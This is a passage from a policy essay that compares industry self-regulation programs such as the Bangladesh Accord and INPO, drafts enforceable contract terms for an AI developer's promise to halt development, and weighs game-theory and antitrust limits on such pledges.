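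By the time the first Accord ended in 2018, factories had fixed more than 80 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections, according to the Accord's own progress reports. Binding arbitration may not have been the main reason. Several North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, had refused to sign, partly over legal liability, and set up their own program, which gave unions no comparable right to arbitrate. That program's own figures also showed that factories had completed most of their repairs. Both programs inspected factories, published the results and stopped members from buying from factories that refused to make repairs, so these features may have mattered more than arbitration.

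### Nuclear operators and peer review

American nuclear operators have perhaps the best reputation for policing themselves. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO had been very successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

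INPO was backed by a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also few operators, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers.

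INPO's effect is hard to measure because every American nuclear operator belonged to it, which leaves no nonmembers for comparison, and the government was tightening its own rules over the same period. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, which would make peer review practical, but those companies compete intensely. A reviewer from a rival would have a reason to exaggerate problems and an opportunity to learn trade secrets.

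### Which features mattered

The table compares the four programs. The column for Responsible Care describes the program before outside certification began.

| Feature | Responsible Care | Carmakers | Bangladesh Accord | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable terms | Few; members chose their own goals | A number and a date, but only for the whole group | Repairs with deadlines | Detailed standards for each plant |
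| Outside verification | None required | Government data | Independent inspectors | Inspectors from INPO and other operators |
| Named claimant | None | None | Two union federations | None, but INPO could alert the regulator |
| Neutral arbiter | None | None | Arbitrators | The regulator |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of association membership | A greater risk of regulation | Breach of contract | Close attention from the regulator |
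| Threat of regulation | General | Explicit but slow | Weak | Immediate |

No single feature was enough to make a pledge hold. The carmakers missed their target even though it was measurable and the data were reliable, and Responsible Care added outside auditors without any clear effect. Andrew King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs combine pressure from campaigners or regulators with impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. That fits these cases reasonably well, but four programs are too few to show which combination works best.

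The Accord is the most useful model for an individual AI pledge because it doesn't depend on a strong regulator. The brands gave someone else the right to enforce their promises, as patent owners did when they promised standards organizations that they would license their patents on reasonable terms.

### Redrafting the promise to halt

OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards has almost none of these features. The table uses example figures to show how a developer could turn the promise into a contract with an independent nonprofit.

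| Term | Enforceable version | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The duty begins when the company's testers or an outside assessor report in writing that they can't rule out that a model is Critical | Delays to some models that turn out not to be Critical |
| Halt | Within 24 hours, the company stops using the model internally and stops training it or any model built from it. It may continue only safeguard tests and safety training that the assessor approves | Idle staff and computers, and a later release |
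| Evidence | The company gives the assessor a dated standard that lists every safeguard, how to test it and the score it must reach. It publishes a version without sensitive details | Critics can hold the company to the scores, and attackers may learn something |
| Decision-maker | The assessor has 14 days to decide whether the standard is complete and adequate. Either side can appeal to three arbitrators, and the halt continues until they rule | Loss of the final say |
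| Notice before amendment | The company announces any change 90 days in advance. The change doesn't apply to models already in training | Less freedom to respond to a competitor |
| Claimant | The nonprofit can start arbitration if it believes the company has broken the agreement | Legal fees and the disclosure of internal documents |
| Remedy | The arbitrators can order a halt. The company also pays $5 million for each day it breaks the agreement, from money it has deposited in advance | Money tied up and at risk |

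The nonprofit would have to promise something in return as consideration. It could agree to keep the company's information confidential and to go to arbitration before making a public accusation. The second promise would be valuable to a company that wants to avoid a dispute during a product launch.

This version would have settled much of the argument over Astra, because the halt would have begun by August 7, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. But "adequate" is still vague, and the contract doesn't specify what happens if several models reach the threshold only by working together. The main improvement is that the company would no longer settle such questions alone.

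The redrafted clause keeps one weakness of the original. The company can end the halt once the safeguards are written down, even if they haven't passed their tests. Promising to continue the halt until they pass would protect the public better, but it would be a new and more demanding promise, whereas the other changes mostly clarify or enforce the existing one.

The trigger would probably be one of the most expensive terms. If a company spends $4 million a day on the computers that train a model, a false alarm that stops the work for 15 days would cost it $60 million, or less if it could use the computers for something else. Losing customers to a rival that releases first could cost far more. Companies may overestimate such costs, though. The European law cost carmakers about €183 per car, according to Kollamthodi, while earlier official forecasts ranged from €430 to €984.

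The daily payment also needs careful drafting. American courts generally won't enforce a fixed payment out of proportion to the harm it is meant to compensate, and a nonprofit suffers little direct harm when a company keeps training a model. The contract could explain how the parties chose the amount, perhaps by estimating the cost of an independent safety investigation. The power to order a halt matters more, because it takes away the time the company gained by breaking its promise.

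The hardest part of the Accord to copy is the claimant. The garment unions represented workers who might die in an unsafe factory, and they didn't depend on the brands for funding. Nobody represents everyone whom a dangerous AI model might harm. A nonprofit could be the claimant, but it might hesitate to start a case against a developer if it needs that developer's permission to study its models. The contract should therefore guarantee access for a fixed period, and the nonprofit should get its funding from someone other than the developer. A large customer, an insurer or a government agency could also be the claimant, and would have more bargaining power.

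### Whether enforcement would discourage pledges

The main objection to enforceable pledges is that companies would make fewer of them. Company lawyers who expect a court to read every sentence will delete the most ambitious ones and add qualifiers such as "where appropriate" to the rest. The public could then get less information and weaker promises than it has now.

There is good evidence that companies limit or avoid commitments that could have legal consequences. OpenAI left its promise to halt out of the framework it wrote to comply with California law. The European carmakers made their target collective and conditional, knowing that failure could lead to regulation. Some retailers refused to sign the Accord partly because of its legal consequences.

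But a lack of enforcement doesn't make companies write clear promises either. Responsible Care was vague about results even though nobody outside the association could enforce it. Weak promises can also attract poor performers. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and suggest that membership could hide poor performance. Losing such promises would do little harm, and the public could learn more about companies from the promises that remained.

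The Accord also shows that enforcement doesn't always drive companies away. About 200 brands accepted binding arbitration, but they signed after a disaster and under heavy pressure from unions and the public. An AI developer without similar pressure would be much less likely to sign.

### A model of pledges with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to think that sanctions can make pledges more useful to companies. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Each can take safety precautions, which require time and money, or skip them and move faster. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

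Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and let *p* be the probability of a disaster. Two careful developers share the prize at normal speed, while two careless ones get it 1.5 times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Ignoring the small cost of precautions, both do better by being careless if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, meaning *p* is below about 33 percent.

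Competition makes developers careless at much higher levels of risk, because a careless developer racing a careful one wins the whole prize. In the model, carelessness tends to spread when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to skip precautions.

Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to be careful before the race begins. A pledge binds only if both developers make one. A developer that breaks it loses speed, while one that refuses to pledge faces no punishment. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is most successful.

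In the lower part of the 33–78 percent range, the most successful strategy was to pledge, be careful if the other developer had also pledged, and punish cheating. For most levels of punishment, this strategy led to less careless behavior than having no pledges and punishing every careless developer. But when punishment was inefficient, some developers pledged and then cheated. The results were similar if an outside institution imposed the punishment.

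This answers part of the objection. A company may be more willing to make a binding promise if the same terms stop its rivals from cheating. But the model has several assumptions that limit what it can show about real AI companies:

- *Every breach is obvious.* Developers are either careful or careless, and can't write a vague promise. The model therefore can't test whether enforcement would make pledges vaguer.
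- *A disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk.* The model treats a 30 percent chance of disaster as worth taking when precautions slow development enough. That would be a terrible conclusion if the disaster could kill members of the public.
- *Both developers must pledge.* Most AI safety frameworks are promises by one company, and bind it whether or not its rivals make similar promises.
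- *Only two developers race at a time.* With more developers, a single company that refused to pledge might be enough to discourage the others.

The model is therefore better evidence for reciprocal pledges than for enforcing the one-sided promises that AI companies usually make.

### Antitrust limits on joint pledges

Reciprocal pledges can also conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If several AI developers agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade, even if it was meant to improve safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would make buildings less safe.

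Antitrust law can also make pledges harder to enforce, because it often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. King and Lenox gave this as one reason why the chemical industry's trade association had limited power over its members.

A joint promise to run the same safety tests is safer than one on when to release a model, because it restricts competition much less. Companies can also consult the authorities first. The European Commission reviewed the carmakers' promise before it took effect and found no competition problem, according to CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules*. American companies can ask the Justice Department how it would view a proposed agreement.

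A developer could avoid most of the risk by signing its own contract with a nonprofit, without consulting its rivals. But it would then have to halt even if they continued, which Anthropic gave as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause.
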